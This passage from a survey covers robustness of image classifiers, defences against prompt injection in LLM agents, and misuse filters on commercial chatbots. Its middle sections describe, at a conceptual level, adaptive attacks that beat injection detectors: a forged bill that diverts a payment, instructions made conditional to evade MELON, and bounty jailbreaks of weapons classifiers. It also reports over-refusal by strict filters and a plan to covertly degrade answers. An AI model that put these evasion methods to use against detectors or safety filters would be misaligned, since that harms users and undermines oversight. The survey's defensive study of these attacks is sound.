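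*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) is the most complete account of progress since then. It covers 186 models, none newer than 2024, from RobustBench, a public ranking that tests defended classifiers with a standard set of four attacks. The most robust CIFAR-10 model is 93.6% accurate on ordinary pictures and 75.28% accurate under attack. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, the best figures are 78.80% and 62.12%, with half the limit on how much the attacker can change each picture. The standard attacks calculate new changes for each model, but nobody redesigns them for each defence, so a determined attacker might do better.

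After seven years of work, an attacker who stays within the limit still fools the best CIFAR-10 model on about one picture in four. The model's ordinary accuracy is also 5.9 points below that of the best undefended classifier, which reaches 99.5%. Across all the CIFAR-10 models tested at this limit, ordinary accuracy averaged 12 points below that of the best undefended model and 7.6 points below that of an undefended network of the same or a similar design. On ImageNet the average gaps were 17.9 and 8.5 points. Only two models in the ranking were more accurate than their undefended counterparts, both by less than half a point.

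Under Raff and colleagues' cost model, if all mistakes count equally, the most robust CIFAR-10 model makes fewer mistakes overall only when more than about 7% of images are attacks.

### Guarantees

A certificate replaces experimental testing with a proof. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) defines it as a formal guarantee that the classifier gives the same answer for every input within a stated distance of the original. Researchers report certified accuracy, the share of pictures that the classifier labels correctly and can certify at that distance. Later attacks cannot lower this figure unless they go outside the distance or the proof is wrong.

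One kind of certificate relies on a limit on how fast the network's score can change. If moving the picture by a distance d never changes the score by more than K · d, then a picture with score f(x) keeps its label for every change smaller than |f(x)| / K. Distance means straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. With a score of 0.6 and K = 1, the safe distance is 0.6. But the limits of successive layers multiply, so ten layers that can each double a difference give K = 1,024, and the safe distance shrinks to about 0.0006.

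Designers therefore build networks from layers that preserve distances exactly, so that K stays at 1. These networks were hard to train at scale, and most had no more than 32 million parameters. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) found a way to keep the layers distance-preserving during training with less computation, and built networks with one to two billion parameters. At a distance of 1, certified accuracy on ImageNet rose by up to 8% over earlier networks of this type, and it was still improving as the networks grew.

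The other main kind, randomised smoothing, works with any classifier. The computer adds random noise to many copies of the picture, classifies each copy and takes the most common answer. *Position* (2025) gives the safe distance:

r = (σ / 2) · [ Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂) ]

Here σ is the strength of the noise, p₁ is a cautious low estimate of the share of copies that get the most common answer, and p₂ is a cautious high estimate for the runner-up. Φ⁻¹ converts a share into standard deviations on a bell curve. With σ = 0.25, a vote of 90% to 10% certifies a distance of 0.32, and 99% to 1% certifies 0.58. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture by 8/255 moves it a distance of 1.74, so these certified distances fall well short of the corners of the region that Mądry and colleagues trained against. More noise certifies a longer distance for the same vote but hides more of the picture.

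Smoothing has generally given higher certified accuracy on large collections than other kinds of certificate, according to *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, but its guarantee is statistical and it takes a lot of computation. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that it usually needs tens or hundreds of thousands of noisy copies of each input. The method in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) cuts certification time nearly tenfold and raises certified accuracy. For CIFAR-10, with distance measured as the sum of all the changes, the best earlier results listed in that paper are 69.8% of pictures certified at a distance of 0.5, 43.7% at 2 and 29.2% at 3. A distance of 3 is equivalent to changing three of a picture's 3,072 colour values from zero to the maximum. The best ordinary classifiers, which offer no guarantee,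 label 99.5% of the pictures correctly.

*Position* argues that certified robustness does not yet imply security. The "Shadow Attack" of Ghiasi and colleagues, described in *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021), shows why. It made changes larger than the certified distance that people still couldn't see, which produced a wrong label with a spoofed certificate. The proof held, but it covered a mathematical distance, which is a poor substitute for what people notice.

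### Are real attackers confined to invisible changes?

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, objected to the way this research was set up. They reviewed more than fifty papers on defences against small changes, looking for a real system whose attackers would have to make changes nobody could see, and found none.

Someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match has to get the video past a copyright detector, but the viewers want the stream to get through and will put up with cropping or a strange border. A spammer who creates an image from scratch has no original picture to stay close to. Many papers used the example of an attacker who subtly alters a stop sign so that self-driving cars miss it. Gilmer and colleagues pointed out that the attacker could instead knock the sign over or put a bag on it, which takes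 no expertise and works in any light. Self-driving cars have to cope with missing signs anyway, because the wind blows them down.

They also doubted that pixel distance measures what people see. Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel is barely noticeable but produces a large pixel distance, while some other changes with an equally large distance are obvious.

To show what the usual tests leave out, they attacked Mądry and colleagues' classifier for handwritten digits, which nobody had broken within its stated limit. Changing only the background, which left the digit readable, reduced its accuracy to zero. Drawing a line across the picture at a random angle also fooled the classifier, with a median of six attempts and no knowledge of the network. The designers had never claimed it could withstand such changes, but a person trying to post a forbidden picture would be free to make them.

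The simplest attack is to submit unaltered pictures until the classifier gets one wrong. Training a classifier to resist small changes can make it more vulnerable to this attack. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's ranking misclassifies 6.4% of unaltered pictures, so an attacker would need about 16 tries on average, compared with 200 for the best undefended model.

Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's authors, disagreed with this last argument in a separate passage. He argued that a classifier's error rate on ordinary pictures is only one consideration for security. An attacker gains more from errors that are easy to find, work every time and carry over to other classifiers, and the fast one-step attack produces such errors. He thought designers should estimate how often attackers will be present and choose a model accordingly.

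Gilmer and colleagues write that the small changes in the 2014 paper were meant as a toy problem that was easy to score, in the hope that its solution would carry over to harder problems. They found that the best solutions so far were networks trained directly on the toy problem, which did not seem to resist other kinds of attack.

In their 2019 guidelines, Carlini and colleagues, including Goodfellow, accept that rules restricting attackers to small changes are very limited and don't match real threats. But they argue that precise rules let researchers check each other's claims, and that a classifier that fails under these rules will almost certainly fail against a less restricted attacker, who can also make small changes.

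Designers can use the small-change test to reject a defence. The thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke failed even though the attacker could make only small changes to an image, so there is no reason to expect them to do better against someone who may also crop, cover or redraw it. But a classifier that passes the test may still be insecure, as the background attack on the digit classifier showed. Before relying on a defence, a designer still needs a threat model based on the people who would attack it.

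## Detectors of prompt injection in language-model systems

Prompt injection attacks a language model through the text it reads. Suppose a user asks an AI agent, a language model that can operate tools such as email and online banking, to pay the bill in a certain file. Whoever wrote the file has added a line telling the agent to send the money to a different account, and the agent may obey it. The user is usually an innocent victim of a prompt injection, whereas in a jailbreak the user tries to get forbidden help from the model.

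The attack works because the user's request and the bill reach the model as one stream of text. In December 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned that language models don't inherently distinguish data from instructions, so defenders may never deal with prompt injection as thoroughly as they have with SQL injection (Help Net Security, 2026, *"Context bombs" can frustrate AI-driven attacks, researchers found*). In SQL injection, an older attack, someone types database commands into a web form. Programmers can stop it by sending their own commands and the form's contents to the database separately.

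Since designers can't yet separate instructions from data inside a language model, many of them place a detector in front of it. The detector is usually a small classifier trained on harmless text and known injections. It scores each email, web page or file before the agent reads it, and the system removes or blocks anything that scores too high. Designers like this because they can add a detector without changing the model. But like designers of spam filters, they face attackers who adapt to the detector, and a missed injection can do more harm than a missed spam email, for example by causing the agent to empty a bank account.

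### Twelve defences and an attack that learns from its failures

Designers usually tested such defences with a fixed list of old attacks. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked twelve defences adaptively instead. Several of the researchers had earlier broken the defended image classifiers. The twelve defences belong to four families:

- **Prompting.** Spotlighting marks which text the model should trust, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. RPO adds a passage, tuned by computer, that discourages harmful answers.
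- **Training.** The designers of StruQ, Meta SecAlign and Circuit Breakers trained the model itself on examples of attacks.
- **Filtering.** Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor are separate detectors.
- **Secret knowledge.** Data Sentinel and MELON run a hidden test that the attacker is not supposed to know about.

RPO and Circuit Breakers mainly target jailbreaks, and the others target prompt injection.

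Every attack repeated the same loop of proposing texts, scoring them, and using the promising ones to write better ones. In the version used most against agents, a language model (Gemini 2.5 Pro) wrote eight candidate texts at a time. The program planted each one in a simulated office, where an agent was working on a user's request, and recorded what the agent did. Another language model rated from 1 to 10 how close the attack had come to succeeding. The program stored the best texts, along with some that differed from them, and gave a selection to the writing model for the next attempt. Against detectors, the writing model also received the detector's verdict and confidence score. The program could make up to 800 attempts in each scenario, which paired one user's request with one goal for the attacker.

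The simulated office comes from AgentDojo, a standard benchmark that includes a fixed attack text. The next table compares that text with the adaptive search against an agent running on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The last column gives the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed when nobody attacked it.

| Defence | Fixed attack succeeded | Adaptive search succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
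| None | 30% | 100% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 73% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 59% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 39% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 39% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 58% |

PIGuard resisted the attacks best. The search typically needed 46 attempts to find a text that worked against it, compared with 13 against the undefended agent. However, with PIGuard the agent completed only about half as many ordinary tasks as it did without a defence.

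Nasr and colleagues report that the fixed attack succeeded as rarely as 1% of the time against the two prompting defences, compared with more than 95% for their search. The 1% comes from Spotlighting on Meta SecAlign, a model already trained to resist injections, on which the fixed attack succeeded only 5% of the time with no other defence. On OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini, the fixed attack never succeeded, even without a defence, so any defence would have appeared perfect in that test. The search succeeded in 75% of scenarios on the undefended GPT-5 Mini. Spotlighting cut that to 47%, so the prompting defences helped more on this model than on the others.

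Defences based on training also failed. The search succeeded 96% of the time against Meta SecAlign, whose designers had reported a 2% success rate for the fixed attack. Against StruQ, an attacking model that improved through trial and error succeeded in every case tested, mostly by writing text that looked like the system's own instructions. Nasr and colleagues compare these results with those for image classifiers, where training against fixed or weak attacks had not made the classifiers resistant to stronger ones.

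### The contest

People also attacked the defences, in an online contest with more than 500 participants, 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. Each contestant wrote a text, watched how the agent reasoned and acted after reading it, and tried again. The scoring rewarded short attacks to encourage contestants to keep revising and find new approaches. The organisers didn't mention that some agents had defences. Contestants produced 265 successful attacks against Spotlighting, 178 against Prompt Sandwiching and 69 against MELON, and collectively beat every challenge.

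On the 29 scenarios that both the contestants and the automated search attempted, the search succeeded in 69% and the contestants as a group in 100%. This comparison favours the contestants, because hundreds of them could try each scenario while the search had a single run. Three contestants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

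The success rate per scenario can be 100% even when most attempts fail. When MELON protected Gemini 2.5 Pro with extended reasoning, only 0.4% of submissions succeeded, down from 11.1% without a defence. But if each submission has a 0.4% chance of success, 500 submissions have an 87% chance of including at least one success. With some other defences, submissions succeeded more often than with no defence. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rate was 24% with PromptGuard and 9% without it. Participants differed in skill and chose how much effort to put into each challenge, so this difference does not show that PromptGuard made the agent weaker, but the results give no sign that it protected the agent.

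### What a secret is worth

The tests of MELON measure how much secrecy helps a defence that departs from Kerckhoffs' principle. MELON runs the agent twice, once normally and once with the user's request replaced by a harmless request to summarise the material that the agent's tools returned. If the agent takes the same action both times, the material must have caused it, and MELON raises an alarm.

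On Meta's Llama-3.3-70B with no defence, the search succeeded in every scenario. With MELON running, it succeeded in 76% of scenarios when the attacker knew nothing about the defence, because some of the texts it found happened to work only in the normal run. It succeeded in 95% when the attacker knew MELON's design and code. The writer quickly learned to make its instructions conditional, so that the agent would behave innocently if its task was only to summarise.

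MELON protected 24% of scenarios while it was secret and 5% once the attacker knew about it, so about four-fifths of its benefit came from secrecy. These figures cover one defence on one model, and results varied a lot between runs of the search. An attacker who didn't know about MELON still succeeded about three times out of four by trying repeatedly, which is how Lowd and Meek's spammer learned about a filter. MELON's designers had published their method, and an operator can't change a published method as easily as an army changes a cipher key.

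Data Sentinel instructs a second language model to repeat a random key and ignore the incoming text. If that model fails to repeat the key, the text probably contains instructions of its own. The key is secret and easy to replace. Nasr and colleagues trained an attacker to write text that passed this check and still changed the main model's task, for example from judging the mood of a review to sorting spam. The main model then did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as if it had no defence. A new key would probably not have stopped their example of a successful text, which only redefines the task and doesn't contain the key.

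### An attacker who sees only the result

Nasr and colleagues gave the attacker a lot of help, including detectors' internal scores and the agent's reasoning, to find out whether anyone could break the defences. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) asked what an ordinary criminal could do. Their attacker doesn't know which defence is running, if any, and learns only whether an injection worked. A language model reviews the results so far, guesses what kind of defence it faces and writes a new text. It does this six times, and the final text has to work on agents handling different users' requests.

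This weaker attacker still found gaps that the fixed attack had missed. On GPT-4o-mini, PIGuard stopped every fixed attack but let through 28% of the new ones. The share that got through rose from 7% to 15% for Protect AI, and from 13% to 33% for DataFilter, which uses a language model to clean incoming text. Giving the attacker a detector's internal scores didn't help much, so hiding those scores, as the owners of image classifiers sometimes do, is unlikely to give much protection.

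One test shows why the detectors miss these texts. A user asked the agent to pay a bill in a file. The fixed attack added a message ordering the agent to make a transfer, and PIGuard removed it. The adaptive attack changed the payment details on the bill and added a notice that the payee's account had changed, without giving the agent any order. PIGuard let the bill through, and the agent paid the attacker. Genuine bills also contain account numbers, and some announce a new account. To catch this attack, a detector would need information about which account is correct, and the text doesn't contain it.

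The agent is most exposed when the user leaves decisions to the text it reads. Ma and colleagues sorted the requests by how much they specified. When a request gave every detail, such as a new address to put on file, attacks on GPT-4o-mini got past PIGuard 17% of the time. When the user told the agent to do whatever a document said, attacks succeeded 54% of the time, although there were only 24 such cases.

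The choice of model mattered at least as much as the detector. With no defence, the adaptive attack succeeded 52% of the time on GPT-4o-mini, 9% on GPT-5.4-mini and 2% on Claude Haiku 4.5. Attackers with more resources may succeed more often. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) reports that models are still vulnerable to injections found by a group of cooperating AI agents.

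### Pop-ups with nothing suspicious to read

Some agents browse the web by looking at pages and clicking. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, showed such agents ordinary-looking pop-ups, such as a notice that the user's session had expired, with a button to sign in again. The button led to the attacker's page or downloaded a file, but its destination was only in the page's code, so a detector that examines the picture of the page has almost nothing to find.

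Zhang and colleagues tested one kind of agent that sees only screenshots and another that also gets a list of the page's buttons and fields. The adaptive attacker knew how each defence worked and had ten tries to reword or restyle a page. Across all the defences, the attack succeeded about 92% of the time on both kinds of agent. Adaptation explains only a small part of this, because the agents were already vulnerable. Without any defence, they fell for the unadapted pages 92% and 89% of the time, and most of the defences hardly changed that. The main agent ran on an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, and the researchers tested the same pages on two other models of modest size.

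Adapting the attack made a large difference where a defence had worked. SnapGuard, a detector that checks how complex the picture is, cut the attack's success rate on the screenshot agent to 24%, but the adaptive attacker raised it to 78%. Showing the agent worked examples of refusing cut the success rate to 37%, and adaptation raised it to 70%.

The researchers also retrained a detector called WARD on their attack pages. The retrained detector stopped all the unadapted attacks, but it flagged 39% of harmless pop-ups for the screenshot agent and 77% for the other agent, compared with 1% before retraining. The harmless pop-ups looked much like the malicious ones, so the detector had apparently learned to flag pop-ups in general.

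### A check on what leaves the system

A designer can also check the model's output with ordinary code instead of another model. Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, put three secrets, such as a login token, into a chatbot's hidden instructions. They ran more than 20,000 attacks on nine configurations, one of which had no defence. The attacker in this study is the chatbot's user and the target is its operator, so the study uses "prompt injection" in a wider sense than the other work in this section. Most of the researchers work for Swept AI, a company that sells security testing.

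A language model wrote ten attacks per round against a chatbot and learned from its answers. Most of the defences looked strong after 25 rounds. In longer campaigns, every defence that worked on the input or the model's instructions failed when used alone. A screen on incoming messages, made of fixed rules and a language-model classifier, failed at round 39, after at most 390 attacks. Telling the model never to reveal its credentials worked until round 49, and putting security rules before and after the user's message worked until round 277. The failures came suddenly after long periods with almost no leaks.

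Deep and colleagues recorded no leaks in 15,000 attacks on an output check, a short piece of code that blocks any answer containing part of the hidden instructions. Prompts can't change how the code behaves, and it only has to match a few known strings, whereas an input screen has to recognise every way of asking for them.

The count of zero leaks is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers counted a leak only when an answer contained the secret or a run of the instructions word for word, which is nearly the same test that the output check applies. They acknowledge that an answer that spelled a secret out letter by letter or put it into a simple code would pass the check and also escape the count. Operators can rely on the check to stop exact copies. Because it needs a known string to look for, it would not stop a payment to the wrong account.

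### Comparing the success rates

These studies all report how often attacks succeed, but they count different things.

| Study | What counts as a success | Attempts allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Nasr and colleagues, automated search | The agent takes the attacker's action at least once in a scenario | 800 per scenario |
| Nasr and colleagues, contest | At least one contestant succeeds in a scenario | Many, by up to about 500 people |
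| Ma and colleagues | The finished text works on one user's request | 6 rounds to write the text |
| Zhang and colleagues | The agent takes the attacker's final step before any alarm, in fresh runs | 10 to choose the page |
| Deep and colleagues | An answer contains hidden text word for word | 5,000 per campaign |

PIGuard's 71% in the search by Nasr and colleagues and its 28% in AutoDojo don't conflict, because the attackers had different information and numbers of attempts, the agents ran on different models, and only the search counted a scenario as lost after a single success. The right measure for an operator depends on whether attackers can practise. An attacker who can set up a copy of the agent can make 800 attempts on it and then use the text that worked, but one who plants a text on a web page and waits needs it to work on whichever agents read it.

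In all of these studies, when a defence had stopped most of the fixed attacks on a vulnerable model, an adaptive attacker did considerably better, unless the defence limited what the agent could do.

### Limiting what untrusted text can cause

That exception is based on the assumption that some injections will get through. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) state in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any consequential action. They describe six ways to build agents that meet this requirement.

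The simplest design for resisting prompt injection is an agent that only chooses from a fixed list of actions and never reads the results of those actions. For example, a customer-service chatbot might fetch a link to the last order or open the password settings. An injection in the order can't affect the chatbot because the model never sees the order.

Another design makes the agent commit to a plan before it reads any outside data. If the user asks it to send today's schedule to their boss, John Doe, the agent writes down two steps: read today's calendar, then email the result to John Doe's address. An injection in a calendar entry can't add a third step or change the address, but it can still change what the email says, so the boss may get a false schedule.

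A stricter design uses two copies of the model, one that takes the user's instructions and operates the tools but never sees untrusted text, and another that reads the untrusted text but has no tools. If the task is to send a message to an email address in a document, the reading copy stores the address in a named variable. The copy with the tools can then address the message to that variable without seeing its contents, and ordinary software fills in the address when it sends the message. In a related design for large numbers of documents, a separate copy of the model reads each file and may answer only yes or no to a question such as whether the file is an invoice, so the most a malicious file can do is get itself wrongly counted as one.

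*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) takes this approach furthest, with a system called CaMeL. The agent turns the user's request into a short program before reading any untrusted text, and the program then calls the tools and the copy of the model that reads that text. CaMeL also tracks where each piece of data came from, so that rules can keep untrusted text out of consequential actions.

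Such a system doesn't have to recognise an attack, so rewording doesn't help the attacker, who may as well know the whole design. Nasr and colleagues left these systems out of their tests because their attack was bound to fail in most of the scenarios. They added that the approach suits a limited set of tasks and makes agents noticeably less useful. Ma and colleagues measured the loss:

| Model | Tasks completed, no defence | With PIGuard | With CaMeL | Adaptive attacks succeeding, no defence | With PIGuard | With CaMeL |
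|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 67% | 44% | 26% | 52% | 28% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 77% | 47% | 53% | 9% | 5% | 2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63% | 33% | 28% | 35% | 5% | 0.3% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 90% | 46% | 39% | 17% | 11% | 0.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70% | 47% | 40% | 2% | 1% | 0.5% |

CaMeL almost eliminated the attacks, but agents using it completed only between a quarter and a half of their ordinary tasks. PIGuard reduced task completion nearly as much on most of the models and protected them less. On Claude Haiku 4.5, installing CaMeL would lower task completion by 30 percentage points to prevent about one attack in a hundred. That would be a poor trade for an agent that books restaurants, though perhaps not for one that moves money, and a more persistent attacker would change the comparison. GPT-5 Mini also appeared immune to the fixed attack, but Nasr and colleagues'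 search succeeded against it in 75% of scenarios.

One drawback of the rules is that somebody has to write them for each kind of task. Ma and colleagues didn't run CaMeL on a second benchmark with more open-ended tasks because it would have needed too many new rules, and other researchers had found that it completed none of those tasks. Their system, ROPE, accepts a sensitive detail only if it can be traced back to the user. On GPT-4o-mini, ROPE completed 60% of tasks on the first benchmark, close to the 67% completed without a defense, and let through 4% of adaptive attacks. On the second benchmark it completed 43%, compared with 47% without a defense. Progent, which restricts the tools that an agent may use, did about as well as ROPE on the first benchmark but completed only 7% of tasks on the second.

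The bill is a hard case for all of these systems. A rule that accepts only account numbers from the user stops the false bill, but it also stops a genuine bill whose account number is only in the file. The user would have to confirm the number or keep a list of known payees. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people approve unsafe actions, so asking for confirmation every time is not safe.

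### The case for detectors

Most people who write injections do not search through hundreds of attempts for one that works. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) summarises what Google and the security company Forcepoint reported in April 2026 about injections on the public web. Google searched an archive that adds two to three billion pages a month. Some injections were pranks, such as a request to write like a bird, and others tried to steal passwords, delete files or make payments. Neither company found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign, though Forcepoint saw the same templates on several websites, which suggests that some of the writers shared tools. Google counted 32% more malicious cases in February 2026 than in November 2025.

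Detectors are good at stopping fixed attacks and openly malicious text. In tests by Ma and colleagues, PIGuard blocked every fixed attack on all five models. In the web-agent study, an older set of pop-ups that openly stated the malicious task succeeded in 35% of runs against an undefended browser agent. They never succeeded when the agent had any one of WARD, SnapGuard or a guard that checks each action against the user's request. Nasr and colleagues broke all four detectors they tried, but they still call detectors a useful but limited part of a defence because they are easy to install and stop opportunists. Raff and colleagues make a similar case for precautions that take little effort.

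However, the evidence from the web has the same gap as the phishing analysts' queue, because Forcepoint looked for stock phrases and would have missed a false bill with no instructions in it. Attackers can also now adapt with few resources. The attacker in AutoDojo needs only a rented language model, a place to post text and six rounds of feedback, and a criminal who buys the tool that wrote such texts needs even less. Detectors also block work and raise false alarms for as long as they run, and this burden is greatest where attacks are rare.

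How far a system can rely on a detector depends on what the agent can do. As Forcepoint pointed out, an agent that only summarises web pages can do little harm if an injection succeeds, and a detector may be enough. An agent that can send email, run commands or pay bills is a much more attractive target. It is better protected by limits on its actions, with the detector used to reduce the number of attacks that reach those limits.

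## Misuse filters on the leading AI chatbots

With a misuse filter, the attacker is the chatbot's user. Companies train chatbots to refuse dangerous requests, but people keep finding jailbreaks, so some companies also run classifiers that screen what users ask and what the model answers. The most demanding filters cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the filters Anthropic built for these subjects. The threat model is a person without scientific training who wants help making a weapon. Such a person can't tell good advice from bad and needs detailed answers to nearly every question, so a trick that works on one question in ten is of little use to them. The designers therefore concentrated on universal jailbreaks, methods that get detailed answers to nearly all the questions in a field, and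 accepted that some single answers would get through.

### From written rules to training data

Few people have ever asked a chatbot for help making a weapon, so developers can't collect real examples as easily as they can collect spam. Anthropic's researchers instead had language models write the examples, starting from a "constitution", a list in plain English of permitted and forbidden content. The chemical version permits explaining high-school chemistry and listing common medications, and forbids help with acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals. Including permitted content keeps the classifier from flagging all chemistry.

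A model without refusal training then wrote questions under every heading, with harmless and harmful answers to them. Software created more examples by translating these, rewording them and wrapping them in known jailbreaks. The researchers also used a model to generate new attacks from descriptions of known jailbreak techniques, and they added a large pool of harmless text. When a new threat appears, they can edit the rules and generate new examples before anyone has attempted it. This proactive defence can still miss attacks that nobody imagined.

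These examples train two language models as classifiers. One reads the user's message. The other reads the answer while the chatbot is writing it, scores it again at each token, and stops it when the score passes a threshold. The training labels apply to complete answers, so this second classifier learns to predict from the opening words whether the whole answer will be harmful. It has to predict early because the user has already read everything that came before the stop.

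### Paid attackers

Anthropic tested a prototype through a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for finding flaws. The company invited 405 of 800 applicants, and about 183 took an active part. Their task was to get answers to ten weapons-related questions, and a report could earn up to $15,000, depending on how many questions it answered. The organisers described the system's design to participants, in keeping with Kerckhoffs' principle. They also told participants which answers had counted and usually let them try once more, which is more help than a real attacker would get.

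An answer counted if it held at least half as much relevant detail as an unprotected model's answer. None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions, though nine answered more than six. When the researchers required full detail, no report answered more than five, and the best participant answered six across all their reports combined. One report seemed to succeed completely because the software around the classifier kept sending up to 128 tokens after the classifier had correctly raised an alarm.

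Sharma and colleagues estimate that the participants worked for 4,720 hours, with a plausible range from 3,242 to 7,417. They based this on usage logs and the participants' own reports, which may overstate the hours. Anthropic paid out $95,000.

The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website, which made it unusable. The bounty therefore showed that a very strict filter can withstand a few thousand hours of skilled effort, which is a much weaker result than showing that a usable filter can.

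To make a usable version, the researchers expanded the list of permitted content, adjusted the thresholds and trained smaller classifiers, this time only on chemical weapons. On software-generated attacks, including kinds left out of training, jailbreaks succeeded 86% of the time against the model alone and less than 5% with the filters. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, the filters raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. They also added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. Users with chemistry questions noticed the refusals more than others did.

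In February 2025 Anthropic put a filtered model online for about a week and invited the public to try to get past the filters and make it answer eight questions. Four people got answers to all eight, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

### A cheaper filter that reads both sides

Anthropic kept paying people to attack the 2025 design. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) reports that testers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries. A vulnerability counted as serious if one attack got at least half-detailed answers to more than five of eight questions. Four of the 13 worked on all eight questions and took an average of 27 hours to find.

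The 2025 design classified questions and answers separately, but some answers can be recognised as harmful only when read with the question. The researchers replaced the two classifiers with one that examines the whole exchange. This increased the computation required by half, so they added a first classifier that uses less computation, screens every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to the second. The first classifier can be allowed many false alarms because they lead to a further check rather than a refusal.

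In the final version, the cheap stage is a linear probe. As a chatbot writes, its network produces a long list of intermediate numbers, called activations, for each token. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results, much as naive Bayes adds up word scores:

probability of harm = σ(W · ψ + b)

Here ψ is the list of activations, W the list of weights, b a constant, and σ a function that maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The chatbot has already computed the activations, so the probe adds almost no computation. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with Google's Gemma 3 models, where a probe on the largest would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier. They train the probe on averages over 16 tokens so that one odd word doesn't trigger it.

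The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second classifier. The system combined the two scores, weighting the probe at 0.55 and the classifier at 0.45. The probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes, so together they did better than two separate classifiers.

| System | Computing cost (2025 design = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities found | Testers' queries | Ordinary traffic refused |
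|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 28 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with probe | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the final version. The one serious vulnerability took 30 hours to find, and nobody found a universal jailbreak.

The savings in computing are clear, but the gain in robustness is less certain. If the final version were only as strong as the 2025 design, and each query had the same small chance of success, the testers would find about four serious vulnerabilities on average, but one or none about 12% of the time. If it were only as strong as the single classifier for the whole exchange, they would find one or none about half the time.

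A bounty also measures only what its participants can do. No participant found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage system without the probe, but expert testers outside the programme did, using automated tools and substantial effort. Government testing bodies in the UK and the US also attacked various versions.

A filter that refuses 0.05% of traffic refuses 500 of every million requests. If one request in a million came from someone trying to build a weapon, at least 499 of those 500 refusals would be mistakes. This is the base-rate problem again, and it is tolerable in a misuse filter only because the absolute number of refusals is so small.

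Like misspelling words in spam, using a jailbreak can make the result less useful to the attacker. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on a set of hard science questions, and its score fell from 74% to 32% with one jailbreak and to 49% with another. The difference worried them because it suggests that attackers could find jailbreaks that reduce the model's performance less.

OpenAI also uses a two-stage filter for biology. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the first classifier only checks whether a conversation is about biology, and a second, which takes more compute, then examines the conversations that are. Anthropic's first stage looks for jailbreak attempts instead. Nasr and colleagues broke Google's filter, Model Armor, with prompt injection, but did not test it on requests for weapons.

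### Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which has the same hacking ability as Claude Mythos, a model it had judged too dangerous for general release two months earlier. The two models differ mainly in their safeguards. Punto Informatico's *Fable 5* lists separate classifiers for cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation, which means training a rival model on Claude's answers. When a classifier is triggered, a weaker Claude model answers instead.

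Answering a flagged request with a weaker model instead of refusing it makes a false positive less annoying, so the designers can make the filter stricter. Suppose a correct verdict scores 1, a missed weapons request −1,000 and a refused harmless request −10. Under the threshold formula from the 2004 spam game, the filter should then refuse whenever the odds of harm exceed 11 to 1,001, or about 1%. If an answer from a weaker model raises the score for a false positive from −10 to −1, the threshold falls to about 0.2%.

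Users still noticed the switch to a weaker model. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" was enough to trigger it. Anthropic had also planned to secretly weaken answers to requests that seemed aimed at developing advanced AI models. After two days of protest, it agreed to switch those users to the weaker model openly. Researchers can now tell when they are getting a worse answer, but attackers can also tell whether the filter flagged each request, which is all the information Lowd and Meek's spammer needed to evade a spam filter.

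According to Punto Informatico, Fable 5 soon became temporarily unavailable after Amazon found a way round its cybersecurity safeguards. It returned on about 1 July with a new classifier. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that this classifier blocks the jailbreak technique behind a set of US export controls "in over 99% of cases". The figure covers only that technique, which Anthropic already knew about.

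In August Anthropic loosened its biology classifier. It rewrote the rules, consulted experts and updated the training data. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, puts the reduction in biology blocks at about 85%. Questions about symptoms, laboratory results and schoolwork should now mostly reach the stronger model, while questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker one.

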